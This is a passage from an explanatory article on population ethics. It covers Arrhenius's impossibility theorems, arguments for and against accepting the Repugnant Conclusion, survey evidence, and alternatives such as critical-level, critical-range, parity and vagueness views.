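By Egalitarian Dominance, population 5 is better than population 4, because both contain a million equally well-off people and those in population 5 are better off, at 3. Finally, to reach population 6, ten people again fall from 3 to −97, and another 1,000 rise from 3 to 100. By transitivity, population 6 is better than population 1.

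Populations 1 and 6 can both be reached from a starting population of 1,000 people at 100 and 1,010 people at 3. We get population 1 by adding another 1,000 excellent lives, and population 6 by adding ten very bad lives and 997,980 lives barely worth living. If 1,000 excellent lives are enough for Weak Quality Addition, population 1 is at least as good as population 6, which contradicts the result of the chain. If more are needed, we can put that many in population 1 and make the later populations larger.

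On the total view, every step of the chain holds, since the total rises each time, and only Weak Quality Addition is false. The proof doesn't depend on adding up welfare, though. Arrhenius notes that it only requires knowing which lives are better than which, so the numbers in the table can serve as labels for welfare levels. The ranking of populations doesn't have to be complete, but it does have to be fully transitive, both to link the slight losses together and to connect population 1 to population 6, because most steps show only that one population is at least as good as another.

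### Doubts about the weaker conditions

Hardly anyone disputes Egalitarian Dominance, but the other conditions have critics, some of whom reject them outright. An essay published by the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that a satisfactory theory should not favour the trade-offs that Arrhenius requires, and that his theorems are therefore no problem for views focused on suffering. On such a view, ten people should not have terrible lives so that a thousand others who were already doing tolerably well can have excellent ones. Anyone who holds this view will reject the first step in the table.

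Weak Non-Sadism is also less secure than it looks. Population 2 has 3,000 excellent lives and ten terrible ones, while population 3 has the same excellent lives and 997,000 that are barely worth living. Someone who rejected Mere Addition because adding many poor lives can make an excellent world worse might well prefer population 2, since its ten terrible lives, though tragic, leave the world mostly excellent. Most people would probably count that preference against rejecting Mere Addition, but Weak Non-Sadism is still less independent of Mere Addition than Arrhenius hoped.

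Another, subtler problem with General Non-Extreme Priority is that it requires the same number of excellent lives to be enough whoever else exists. The proof uses the condition twice, in very different populations. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, a much shorter presentation of all six proofs, the philosopher Teruji Thomas notes that some of Arrhenius's informal statements let the number depend on the rest of the population, and that the proofs then fail. One might think, for example, that excellent lives matter more when there are few of them, so no fixed number would always be enough. The informal version of the condition is very plausible, but the exact version assumes something that a total utilitarian would find more natural than other people do.

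Thomas also found a mistake in the sixth proof. In Arrhenius's wording of Weak Quality Addition, the very bad lives can be different for each starting population. In the example, the starting population includes 1,000 excellent lives because that many are needed to make up for ten very bad ones. But including them changes the starting population, so the condition might now require twenty very bad lives. We would then need 2,000 excellent lives, which would change the starting population again, and the process might never end. The proof works if the condition fixes the very bad lives first and then applies to every starting population, as in the version given above. This condition is slightly stronger, so the corrected theorem is slightly weaker. Thomas thinks that giving up the stronger condition is not much less repugnant than giving up the original, but admits that the difference is hard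 to grasp.

### Whether welfare comes in small steps

The proof also assumes that a finite number of slight losses can take someone from an excellent life to a terrible one, which later writers call Finite Fine-Grainedness. Thomas suggests thinking of a slight loss as the loss of the welfare from one gram of chocolate. Arrhenius instead requires only that there be a finite number of welfare levels between any two. If there is always another level in between, he says, we can use a finite series of those levels. But this works only if each step in the series is slight, because General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism are much less plausible for large losses.

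In *Some possibilities in population axiology*, Thomas (2018) argues that we cannot take this for granted. He uses an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a soul waiting to be born can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If they are right, we cannot get from the oyster's life to one as good as Haydn's, at least not by adding days.

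We can describe such a view by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. We compare two lives by their higher goods and use the lower goods only to break ties. We compare populations in the same way, using the total for each kind of good. This is called a lexical view because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

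If slight differences involve only lower goods, a lexical view can satisfy all five of Arrhenius's conditions. Excellent lives contain higher goods and lives barely worth living do not, so adding excellent lives is better than adding any number of people at welfare 3. Non-Elitism still holds for slight losses, but applying it repeatedly never takes anyone from an excellent life to one barely worth living, because that would require losing a higher good. The chain therefore breaks between populations 3 and 4.

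This requires a real gap somewhere between the two kinds of life. Love, knowledge and autonomy all seem to come in degrees, and it's hard to believe that losing a tiny amount of any of them could be a large loss. But a life may need several of these goods together to be excellent, so that losing one altogether makes a big difference. No theory of welfare is good enough to settle this, and it would be awkward if the whole problem depended on the answer.

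### Thornley's version with risk

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Elliott Thornley (2021) avoids relying on small steps in welfare by ranking prospects, which are options that may lead to different populations with different probabilities. Even when a loss of welfare is large, the risk of suffering it can always increase by a small amount. Real choices are nearly always between prospects, since nobody who has a child or changes a law knows exactly who will exist as a result.

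Thornley therefore replaces slight losses with slight increases in risk. A defender of the lexical view might count losing autonomy as a large loss, and refuse to let one person lose it so that others can have more mild pleasure. Thornley's version of Non-Elitism requires only that some tiny increase in that person's risk of losing it be acceptable if enough worse-off people gain. The increase could be one in a million, or one in a number with a hundred zeros.

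If adding a one-in-a-million risk of losing autonomy is acceptable when five other people gain, we can repeat the trade a million times, with five different people gaining each time. The person's risk rises from zero to certainty, and five million people gain. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the original prospect, so the certain loss is acceptable. The same reasoning restores General Non-Extreme Priority, and the rest of Arrhenius's proof then goes through despite the gap.

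The weak point is the requirement that the same increase in risk be acceptable every time. In a discussion of the paper, commenter Michael St. Jules described a lexical view on which lower goods have a limited total value. On this view, some risk is always small enough to be worth taking for the sake of others, but how small depends on what the rest of the population is like. Thornley replied that the view satisfies only weaker versions of the conditions, and agreed with St. Jules that the theorems depend heavily on the increase being the same every time. The same doubt applied to General Non-Extreme Priority. Refusing to let anyone face even a one-in-a-million risk for the sake of any number of other people is still hard to defend, so Thornley's theorem leaves lexical views in a worse position than before.

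### The ways out

Arrhenius draws a bleak conclusion from the sixth theorem. At least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and if a justified theory has to be consistent with all of them, no moral theory can be justified. Most philosophers prefer to decide which belief to give up. Greaves describes choosing a population axiology as choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to lose, and there are four main choices:

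- **Accept the Repugnant Conclusion.** The total view does this, and it satisfies every other population principle in Ng's arguments and in the sixth theorem.
- **Reject a different principle.** The average view gives up Mere Addition and Dominance Addition. Other theories limit the value of extra lives, or deny that small gains can add up to the value of an excellent life.
- **Leave A and Z unranked.** Both Quality and the Repugnant Conclusion are then false. This is compatible with the argument from A+, but the argument from A* still makes Z better than A. To avoid that, we would have to weaken Dominance Addition so that A* is merely not worse than A.
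- **Deny that "better than" is transitive.** Temkin and Rachels take this route, which lets us say that A* is better than A and Z is better than A* without concluding that Z is better than A.

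## Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Accepting that Z is better than A preserves more of the principles than any other response, since it requires rejecting only Quality and Weak Quality Addition. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), and Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), argue that Z is better and that our feeling to the contrary is mistaken.

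### The argument through A*

Huemer's main argument has the same two steps as the proof with A*, but Huemer also defends each premise.

1. **A* is better than A.** Huemer bases this on the Modal Pareto Principle: if everyone who would exist in either of two outcomes would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, then the first is better. The original 1,000 people prefer A* because they each gain a point. The other 99,000 prefer it because a life slightly worth living is better for them than no life.
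2. **Z is better than A*.** This follows from Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, which Huemer thinks could be false only if equality itself made things worse, and almost nobody believes that.

Some philosophers would object to step 1 that people who never exist have no welfare, so we can't say that existing is better for them. Huemer replies that A* is better for everyone who exists in both outcomes, and counting the others only adds to its advantage. This gives Dominance Addition some support that doesn't come from Mere Addition. Anyone who still thinks A* is worse must accept that nobody in either outcome has a selfish reason to prefer A.

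Tännsjö breaks step 2 into smaller changes. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he argues that each change is an improvement because the worse-off gain more in total than the better-off lose. In our example, we could go from A* to Z in 98 changes. In each change, the 1,000 best-off people lose one point each (1,000 in total), and the other 99,000 gain about 2,020 points in total. The same people exist throughout, so nobody can object that the gains go to people who might not have existed.

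Huemer also defends transitivity, which joins the two steps, by arguing that denying it leads to a contradiction. Suppose there are four unrelated things, and w is better than x, x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than w. Having both w and y should be better than having both x and z, because w is better than x and y is better than z. But having both x and z should also be better than having both w and y, because x is better than y and z is better than w. The argument assumes that combining the things doesn't change their value. Someone who denies transitivity could question that assumption for populations, since putting two populations in one world creates a third population with features of its own.

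The argument works whenever Z's total is even slightly higher than A's, so Huemer accepts the total view as well as the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Arguments that do not need A*

Huemer also has arguments for people who reject step 1. In one example, Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to have the child. They have a daughter, Sally, and everything goes as expected. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never existed.

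Most people would find the advice reasonable and the remark offensive, though the two differ only in tense. Huemer thinks the second reaction is correct, because we sympathise more easily with Sally once she exists. If he is right, a new good life can make up for small losses to other people. But the remark would be cruel even if it were true, which may explain much of our reaction. Sally's life is also well worth living, so the example provides little evidence about lives at welfare 3.

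Another argument compares four situations. The numbers here measure how well off someone is at the time, rather than over a whole life.

1. One person is at 20 for five minutes.
2. One person is at 10 for ten minutes.
3. Two people are at 10 for five minutes each, one after the other.
4. Two people are at 10 for five minutes each, at the same time.

Huemer argues that each situation is at least as good as the one before. Suppose the person in situation 1 watches a music video while eating a cucumber sandwich, and each pleasure is worth 10. If neither pleasure affects the other, enjoying them one after the other is just as good, as in situation 2. In situation 3, somebody else eats the sandwich and enjoys it just as much. Whether the two people live at the same time makes no difference.

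So doubling the number of people is at least as good as doubling their welfare. Suppose the same is true of multiplying by 100, and start with 1,000 people at welfare 3. Multiplying their number gives Z, which has 100,000 people at welfare 3, while multiplying their welfare gives 1,000 people at 300, which is better than A. Z is at least as good as the population at 300, so Z is better than A.

The first comparison is the doubtful one, because an excellent life may not be equivalent to a large number of small pleasures, however we arrange them in time. Anyone who would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, no matter how long the oyster lived, already denies that more time can always make up for lower quality, and has no reason to think that more people can.

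Huemer's simplest argument is that lives worth living are good, and more of a good thing is better. This leads to the Repugnant Conclusion unless each extra life adds less value than the last, so that the total never exceeds some limit. Extra money matters less to the rich because it adds less to their welfare, but that explanation can't apply to welfare itself.

Limiting the total value of good lives also has a strange result. Suppose a world has one person at −10 and a million people at 10, which hardly seems bad overall. If good lives can never be worth more than a billion points in total, while every bad life counts in full, then more than 100 million copies of this world would be bad overall, even though the proportion of happy people stays the same. We could avoid this by limiting the badness of bad lives too, but then one more miserable life would hardly matter in a world that already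 had enough of them.

### Why our reaction to Z might be wrong

Huemer still has to explain why Z seems worse than A to so many people. Perhaps we ask ourselves which world we would rather live in. We would choose A, but in doing so we ignore how many people each world contains. If this is the source of the intuition, then the intuition is not evidence about whether numbers matter, which is the point in dispute.

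Huemer mentions a fairer question that Tännsjö proposed: would you prefer a small chance of living in A, and otherwise to stop existing, or the certainty of living in Z? With our numbers, the chance would be one in a hundred. Z is much more attractive on those terms, although the answer also depends on how we feel about risk and death. In any case, this explanation doesn't fit Parfit's stated reason for preferring A, that most of the good things in life have disappeared from Z.

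Our reaction to Z may also come from an inability to grasp very large numbers, as Ng suspected. A billion years of pleasure sounds hardly better than a million, although it is a thousand times as long. We are also bad at seeing how small amounts build up. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after fifty folds, but it would be about 18 million miles. If these weaknesses explain our reaction to Z, we would have that reaction whether or not Z's size made it better.

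We can test this by dividing both populations by 1,000. The choice is then between one person at 100 and a hundred people at 3, numbers anyone can picture. If the single excellent life still seems better, large numbers are not the whole explanation.

A third possibility is that we picture the lives in Z as worse than they are. Huemer points out that it is hard to tell a life at −1 from a life at 2. If we picture everyone in Z at −1, we are correctly judging a different population, which the total view also ranks below A.

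Tännsjö goes further and suggests that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living, so that Z would be much like the world we know. Petersen's *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* objects that this claim is controversial and that Tännsjö addresses the wrong comparison. Even if our own lives are at 3, the lives in A are at 100, and we may have little idea how much would be lost by giving them up.

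Tännsjö also argues that the Repugnant Conclusion counts against the total view only if every instance of it seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. This condition is too strong, because the total view implies every instance and one false instance would refute it.

At most, these explanations remove a reason for thinking that Z is worse. They don't show that Z is better, and they also cast doubt on the arguments that it is. If we can't tell a life at −1 from a life at 2, we should be less confident that adding 99,000 lives at 1 is harmless.

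### What surveys have found

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one, 213 Americans compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with larger, less happy ones. The happiness scale ran from −100 to 100, with zero as neutral, and the instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Some participants were told to answer quickly and others to think hard. In the table, 1 means the smaller civilisation is definitely better, 4 means they are equally good, and 7 means the larger one is definitely better.

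| Larger civilisation | Average answer, quick | Average answer, reflective |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants would accept somewhat lower welfare in exchange for a larger population, but not a drop to 50, even for a billion people. Caviola and colleagues expect that people would also reject a huge population at a welfare level of 1, but they didn't test this. A life at 50 is well above neutral, so it is hard to explain the results by saying that people mistook barely good lives for bad ones.

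Making the larger civilisation 10,000 times bigger hardly changed the answers, which fits the idea that people struggle with large numbers. But when another 248 participants judged unhappy civilisations, the same increase moved the average by 0.68 points for quick answers and 1.03 for reflective ones. People can apparently respond to large numbers when suffering is involved, so they may care less about extra happy people for some other reason.

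A further experiment with 482 participants raises problems for both sides. Participants tended to prefer 1,000 people at 100 to the same people plus 1,000 others at 10, which goes against Mere Addition. Those who judged unhappy populations tended to rate 1,000 people at −100 as worse than the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. Adding people in agony raises the average here, but it is hard to believe that it makes things better. Defenders of Z can reasonably say that people who judge this way rely too much on averages. But Huemer also claims that his premises are firm and widely shared. When asked in general terms, these participants said that adding happy people is good even if those people are less happy than average, but they did not apply anything like step 1 consistently.

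In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) asked 543 participants to endorse general principles and judge particular cases, then showed them where their answers conflicted. Participants were more likely to give up a principle than a judgment about a case. For A and Z, Huemer instead recommends keeping the principles and giving up the judgment that A is better.

More recent evidence is more favourable to the total view. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, gave 115 British adults 22 tasks in which they divided resources between two groups. In some tasks, one group would exist only if the participant chose to create it. Allanson and Robson classed 63.3 percent of participants as maximising total health and 21.5 percent as maximising the average. However, 54.4 percent would create people only if those people could reach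 some minimum level of health. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the total view, because zero on the scale meant the worst health imaginable, and a life can stop being worth living at a level well above that.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Arrhenius introduced in 2003, is a harder problem for defenders of Z because the larger population includes terrible lives. If we add 1,000 people at −100 to Z, its total falls from 300,000 to 200,000, which is still twice A's total. On the total view, a population with 1,000 terrible lives and 100,000 lives barely worth living is therefore better than one with 1,000 excellent lives. However many terrible lives we add, enough additional lives at 3 will outweigh them.

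One reply is that we already accept serious harm for the sake of small benefits. Huemer borrows the philosopher Alastair Norcross's example of speed limits. Lower limits would save lives, but few people want to lower them drastically, because everyone's journeys would take longer. The comparison is imperfect because most drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas the people at −100 get nothing in return.

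Huemer also argues that enough happy lives must be able to make up for some unhappy ones, since otherwise it would be bad for humanity to continue. But one could agree that lives like the best of ours can make up for terrible lives and still deny that lives at welfare level 3 can.

Ordinary intuitions may not be as strict as this objection requires. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 86 participants said what mix of people at 1 and people at −100 would make a world worth having. On average, they thought 82 percent at 1 was enough, whereas the total view requires more than 99 percent. This large gap suggests that participants didn't take the scale literally, so the result is weak evidence that they would accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

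### Do other views avoid it?

The most ambitious reply is that nearly every view has the same problem. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, point out that philosophers usually compare A and Z as if nobody else ever existed, but real choices always leave some lives unaffected, including those of everyone who has already died.

Suppose that a million other people live at welfare 1, whatever we choose. The average view then gives these results:

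| | Average on its own | Average with the million others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.099 |
| Z | 3 | 1.182 |
| Z plus 500 people at −100 | 2.488 | 1.136 |

On its own, A has by far the highest average. With the million others, Z is better than A, and remains better even after we add 500 terrible lives. This is because adding n people with average welfare w to N people with average welfare b gives a new average of b + n(w − b)/(N + n). When N is very large, the result depends mostly on n(w − b), which is 99,000 for A and 200,000 for Z. The average view then works much like the total view, except that it measures welfare from b instead of zero.

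The average view can even favour the low-quality lives when the total view does not. In Spears and Budolfson's example, ten people have welfare of −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a point. The total view favours adding the ten good lives, but the average view favours adding the 10,000, because they bring the negative average closer to zero.

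Spears and Budolfson prove a general version of this result. It applies to complete, transitive rankings on which a small group has almost no effect on the overall level of welfare once everyone else is numerous enough. The ranking must also meet a modest condition about populations whose members are all equally well off. For example, it is enough that a population of equally good lives is always better than one of equally bad lives. All such rankings, including the total and average views, imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion for some set of unaffected people.

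This theorem doesn't apply to a few views, including those on which only the worst-off person matters. Spears and Budolfson therefore extend the definition of the Repugnant Conclusion to include cases in which tiny benefits go to people who will exist anyway, and argue that every plausible ranking implies some version of the extended conclusion. They conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion can't help us choose between theories.

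This depends on whether the unaffected people are irrelevant. A defender of the average view can say that they change the comparison. On its own, A is a world of excellent lives, but when a million others at 1 are added, almost everyone has a poor life whichever option we choose. Preferring Z is less shocking then, and it doesn't violate Quality, which compares a whole population of excellent lives with a whole population of poor ones. The theorem also assumes transitivity, so it doesn't challenge Temkin or Rachels, who could even take it as a further reason to doubt that assumption.

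The view that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion has wide support. Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors endorsed it in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021).

The signatories agree on this claim despite disagreeing about much else, though their number doesn't make it true. Ng and Tännsjö accept the total view, while Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber developed a theory that avoids Parfit's version of the conclusion by giving less weight to people who are better off. The agreement leaves open whether Z is better than A and which theory is correct. Someone could sign the statement and still think Z is worse, as long as they would weigh that judgment against the problems with the other theories.

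## Keeping transitivity by giving up something else

Many people who have heard the case for Z still think A is better. If "better than" is transitive, they have to reject one of the principles in Ng's arguments or leave some populations unranked. Those who reject a principle usually reject Mere Addition.

### Views that reject Mere Addition

The average view rejects Mere Addition, and so do two other kinds of theory. As before, X has n people with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ, and a higher V(X) means a better population:

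- **Critical-level view:** V(X) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed welfare level above zero
- **Variable-value view (Ng's version):** V(X) = f(n) × average welfare, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ and k is between 0 and 1

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a critical-level view, on which adding a person makes things better only if that person's welfare is above a critical level, c. If c is 5, a life at 3 is good for the person living it, but adding it lowers the value of the outcome by 2.

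On Ng's view, each extra person raises f(n) by less than the one before, and f(n) never reaches 1/(1 − k), which is 1,000 if k is 0.999. The view therefore works much like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones.

| | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | 100 | 1.99 | 3 |
| Critical level of 5 | 95,000 | −301,000 | −200,000 |
| Ng's view, k = 0.999 | about 63,230 | 1,990 | 3,000 |

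All three views rank A first, Z second and A+ last. They accept that Z is better than A+, but they reject the first step of the argument for Z, which is that A+ is not worse than A.

Critical-level views also violate Dominance Addition. With a critical level of 5, A* has a value of −300,000, far below A. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) describes a case that is harder to accept. Suppose 1,000 people live at 3, which gives a value of −2,000. If their welfare rises to 4 and another 2,000 people join them at 4, the value falls to −3,000. The change is therefore for the worse on the critical-level view, even though everyone is better off than anyone was before, there is no inequality, and both the total and the average have risen.

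A critical level also leaves a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, about lives just above that level. A population of 100,000 people at welfare 6 has a value of 100,000, more than A's. Parfit thought this would be much less repugnant if lives just above the critical level were reasonably good, which is a reason to set the level high. But any critical level creates a sharp break. With c at 5, one person at 5.01 is better than any number of people at 4.99. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, points out that the difference between two such lives might be a single hangnail.

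Ng's view has no fixed level of this kind, but its ranking of A and Z depends on k. Ng would set k close to one, so that adding good lives to a moderately sized population still counts as an improvement. If k is 0.999999, however, A scores about 99,950 and Z about 285,490, so Z is better. The view still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in the strict sense, because 31,000 people at 100 would be better than any number at 3. But anyone who objected to ranking Z above A would still have that objection. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson 2021) makes a similar point about the real world. It assumes some very weak instances of Mere Addition and plausible figures for how many people have lived and will live, and how well. Variable-value views then imply conclusions that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejected the total view for being repugnant.

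The philosopher Theodore Sider found a variable-value formula that keeps Mere Addition. It lists the good lives from best to worst and adds up their welfare, multiplying the first life's by 1, the second's by k, the third's by k² and so on. Bad lives go in a separate list, starting with the worst. With k at 0.999, A scores about 63,230, A+ about 63,600 and Z 3,000. A+ therefore ranks best, which violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.

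This formula favours the best-off people to an extreme degree. If k is 0.9, two people at 50 score 95, while one at 60 and one at 39 score 95.1. The second pair scores higher even though it has less total welfare and shares it unequally. In a world where 100 people live at −100, adding one more person at −100 and one at 1 counts as an improvement, because the extra miserable life has hardly any weight. Sider did not endorse the formula because of what it implies about distribution.

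### The Sadistic Conclusion

Suppose we must add either one life at −10 or 100 lives at 3 to an existing population. With a critical level of 5, the bad life contributes −15 and the good lives contribute −2 each, or −200 in all. So on this view it is better to add the bad life. Eight lives at 3 would be enough for this result, since they contribute −16. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones when nobody else is affected.

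The average view implies it in a more extreme form. Adding one person at −10 to A lowers the average from 100 to 99.89, while adding 100 people at 90 lowers it to 99.09. On the average view, adding one bad life is therefore better than adding a hundred excellent ones. Ng's view has similar implications. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and the starting population is one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

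Critical-level views also have this problem when we compare whole populations. A thousand people at −100 have a value of −105,000, and Z has a value of −200,000. So on these views, a world where everyone's life is terrible is better than one where everyone's life is slightly worth living.

One reply is that the name "Sadistic Conclusion" is unfair, because nobody who holds a critical-level view takes pleasure in bad lives or thinks it good to create them. The view implies only that, when adding either of two groups of people would be regrettable, adding the larger group can be worse. Parfit agreed that the name was unfair, but said he could not see how the view could be true.

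A better reply is that the Sadistic Conclusion adds little to what these views already admit. If adding some good lives makes the world worse, adding enough of them will often make it worse than adding one slightly bad life would. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, give weak conditions under which a ranking satisfies Mere Addition if and only if it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. If they are right, we shouldn't count violating Mere Addition and implying the Sadistic Conclusion as separate objections. But the equivalence can equally make Mere Addition harder to reject, because someone who gave it up lightly may not have realised that they had to accept the Sadistic Conclusion too.

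We could also count lives between zero and the critical level as adding nothing, instead of subtracting from the total. But if lives at 1 and lives at 4 both add nothing, it makes no difference whether everyone in a population is at 1 or at 4, even though they would all be much better off at 4. Parfit calls this the Callous Conclusion, and it seems no easier to accept.

### Neutral additions and critical ranges

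If safer roads save some people's lives, many of those people will go on to have children. Economists who put a value on road safety count the benefit to the people saved, but not the lives of their descendants. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), the philosopher John Broome uses this omission to illustrate what he calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person is in itself neither good nor bad. The intuition covers a wide range of lives, but not those full of suffering, and perhaps not extremely good ones.

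"Neutral" can't mean "equally good" here. Suppose we add one person to A at either 8 or 2, both in the neutral range. If each of the larger populations is exactly as good as A, the two are equally good. But the one with the person at 8 is better, since that person is better off and everyone else is the same. So at most one welfare level can be neutral in this sense.

The natural way to keep transitivity is to give up completeness and say that the larger populations are neither better nor worse than A, nor equally good. A critical-range view does this by using a range of critical levels. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every level in the range. If one population has the higher value at some levels and the other has the higher value at others, the two are unranked.

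If the range runs from 0 to 10, we only have to check 0 and 10, because the difference between two populations' values changes steadily between them.

| Critical level | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 199,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 | −801,000 | −700,000 |

A has the lowest value of the three when the level is 0 and the highest when it is 10, so it is unranked against both A+ and Z. Z is better than A+ at every level in the range, because the two contain the same number of people and so a change in the level affects them equally.

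This view satisfies both principles in Ng's first argument, which shows only that A is not at least as good as Z. But it violates Dominance Addition, because it also leaves A* unranked against A.

The drawback is that neutral lives can cancel out almost anything. Take A, lower all 1,000 people from 100 to −100, and add 50,000 people at 5. At a critical level of 0 the value rises from 100,000 to 150,000, and at 10 it falls from 90,000 to −360,000, so the new population is unranked against A. On this view, ruining a thousand excellent lives has not made things worse, because we added enough people whose existence was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". We would expect a bad change combined with a neutral one to be bad. Broome ultimately rejects the intuition of neutrality as a claim about goodness.

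Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is acceptable. An unranked addition is not an addition of zero value, so there is no reason to expect it to leave other judgments as they were. The reply gains some support from what happens if we forbid greediness altogether. Suppose we ignore anyone who exists in only one of two outcomes and let the other person's welfare decide. Then consider two possible people, Ann and Ben:

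| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | does not exist |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | does not exist | 2 |

Outcome 1 is better than 2, and 2 is better than 3, because Ann is better off each time. Outcome 3 is better than 4, and 4 is better than 1, because Ben is better off each time, so the ranking forms a circle. Norihito Sakamoto proves in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2024) that the same happens with any larger number of people, even if only one person can be ignored and everyone else must be better off. Anyone who wants to keep betterness free of circles must therefore let neutral lives cancel at least some improvements, but it is no easier to believe that they can cancel the ruin of everyone in A.

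### Parity and imprecision

Arrhenius doubts that someone who cares only about welfare has any reason to leave A and Z unranked. If we can compare everyone's welfare, it is unclear what makes the two populations hard to compare. They may be hard to compare because we have no exact rate for trading numbers of people against quality of life, just as Sen's Ashraf had none for trading a city's history against lives.

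The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the usual list of relations (better, worse and equally good) is missing a fourth, which she calls parity. Parfit borrows her example of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems greater, and they can hardly be exactly equal. But we can compare scientists with composers, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. On Chang's view, Einstein and Bach are therefore on a par.

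Parfit keeps the three usual relations but says they can be imprecise, so he would call Einstein and Bach imprecisely equal. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016) argues that people attracted to imprecision should accept parity instead, and that parity offers a more ecumenical solution to Parfit's problem. On both proposals, "not worse than" is no longer transitive.

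In the last paper he published on the subject, Parfit used imprecision against an argument in which each population is much larger than the one before and its members are slightly worse off. If a big enough increase in numbers always makes up for a slight loss of quality, the chain ends at a world like Z. Parfit denied that it always does. He thought neighbouring populations were at most imprecisely equal, even though the last was worse than the first.

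Parfit compares this with people who stop developing at different ages. It may be false that the best adult lives are better than any number of the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, and the same may be true of 12 and 11, and so on down to 1. But Parfit thought that the best adult lives were better than any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures. This is a lexical view, like the one about Haydn and the oyster, with a blurred boundary instead of a sharp one, which would be hard to believe.

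Imprecision is a weaker reply to the argument through A*. Parfit accepted that a population like A* is better than A, so he rejected Non-Anti-Egalitarianism outright, arguing that Z has lost the best things in life.

Parfit's response to a third argument was weaker. This argument applies the same two steps to much smaller changes. It starts with 1,000 people at 100. The first step raises them to 101 and adds a billion people at 95, and the second puts everyone at 99. The second step takes 2 points from each of the thousand and gives 4 to each of the billion, and no great good disappears. To stop the chain, Parfit had to say that the second step is not an improvement. He admitted that this claim was implausible in itself, but thought it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. His position is consistent, but someone who finds Z only mildly repugnant will make the opposite choice.

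Thornley places the imprecision within each life. If a child must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly, the trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and removing one pea need not change that. A life of great highs and lows may likewise be neither better nor worse than a drab one of muzak and potatoes, even if we add some ketchup to the drab one. A critical range can't account for this, because changing the critical level never affects how two populations of the same size compare. Thornley therefore replaces the single welfare scale with separate scales for different goods and bads, with imprecise exchange rates between them. Thornley argues that the resulting view avoids every form of sadism and the worst forms of repugnance and greediness.

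### Vagueness

Another possibility is that A and Z do have a ranking, but "better" is too vague to settle it. Similarly, someone with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, though there is no third state in between. Broome interprets the critical range this way. Thornley lists the philosopher Mozaffar Qizilbash among those who see the range as one of parity, while *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021) cites him among those who attribute apparent gaps in value to vagueness.

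On a standard account of vagueness, a claim is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Suppose the critical level is somewhere between 0 and 10, but it is indeterminate where. Z is better than A if the level is below about 2.02, and worse if it is higher. It is then indeterminate which is better, but the ranking is still complete in a sense, because it is definitely true that one is better or they are equal.

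This has an awkward result that parity does not. If the exact level is below 3, enough lives at 3 are better than A, as in the Repugnant Conclusion. If it is above 3, adding enough lives at 3 is worse than adding a life of torment, as in the Sadistic Conclusion. Unless the level is exactly 3, we have to accept one of these conclusions, even though vagueness prevents us from saying which.

### "Almost better"

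If some steps in Parfit's chain are not improvements, we need to explain why they all look like improvements. People feel unsure or disagree when they compare Einstein with Bach, but nearly everyone leans towards the larger of two neighbouring populations in the chain. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this is because each population is almost better than the one before.

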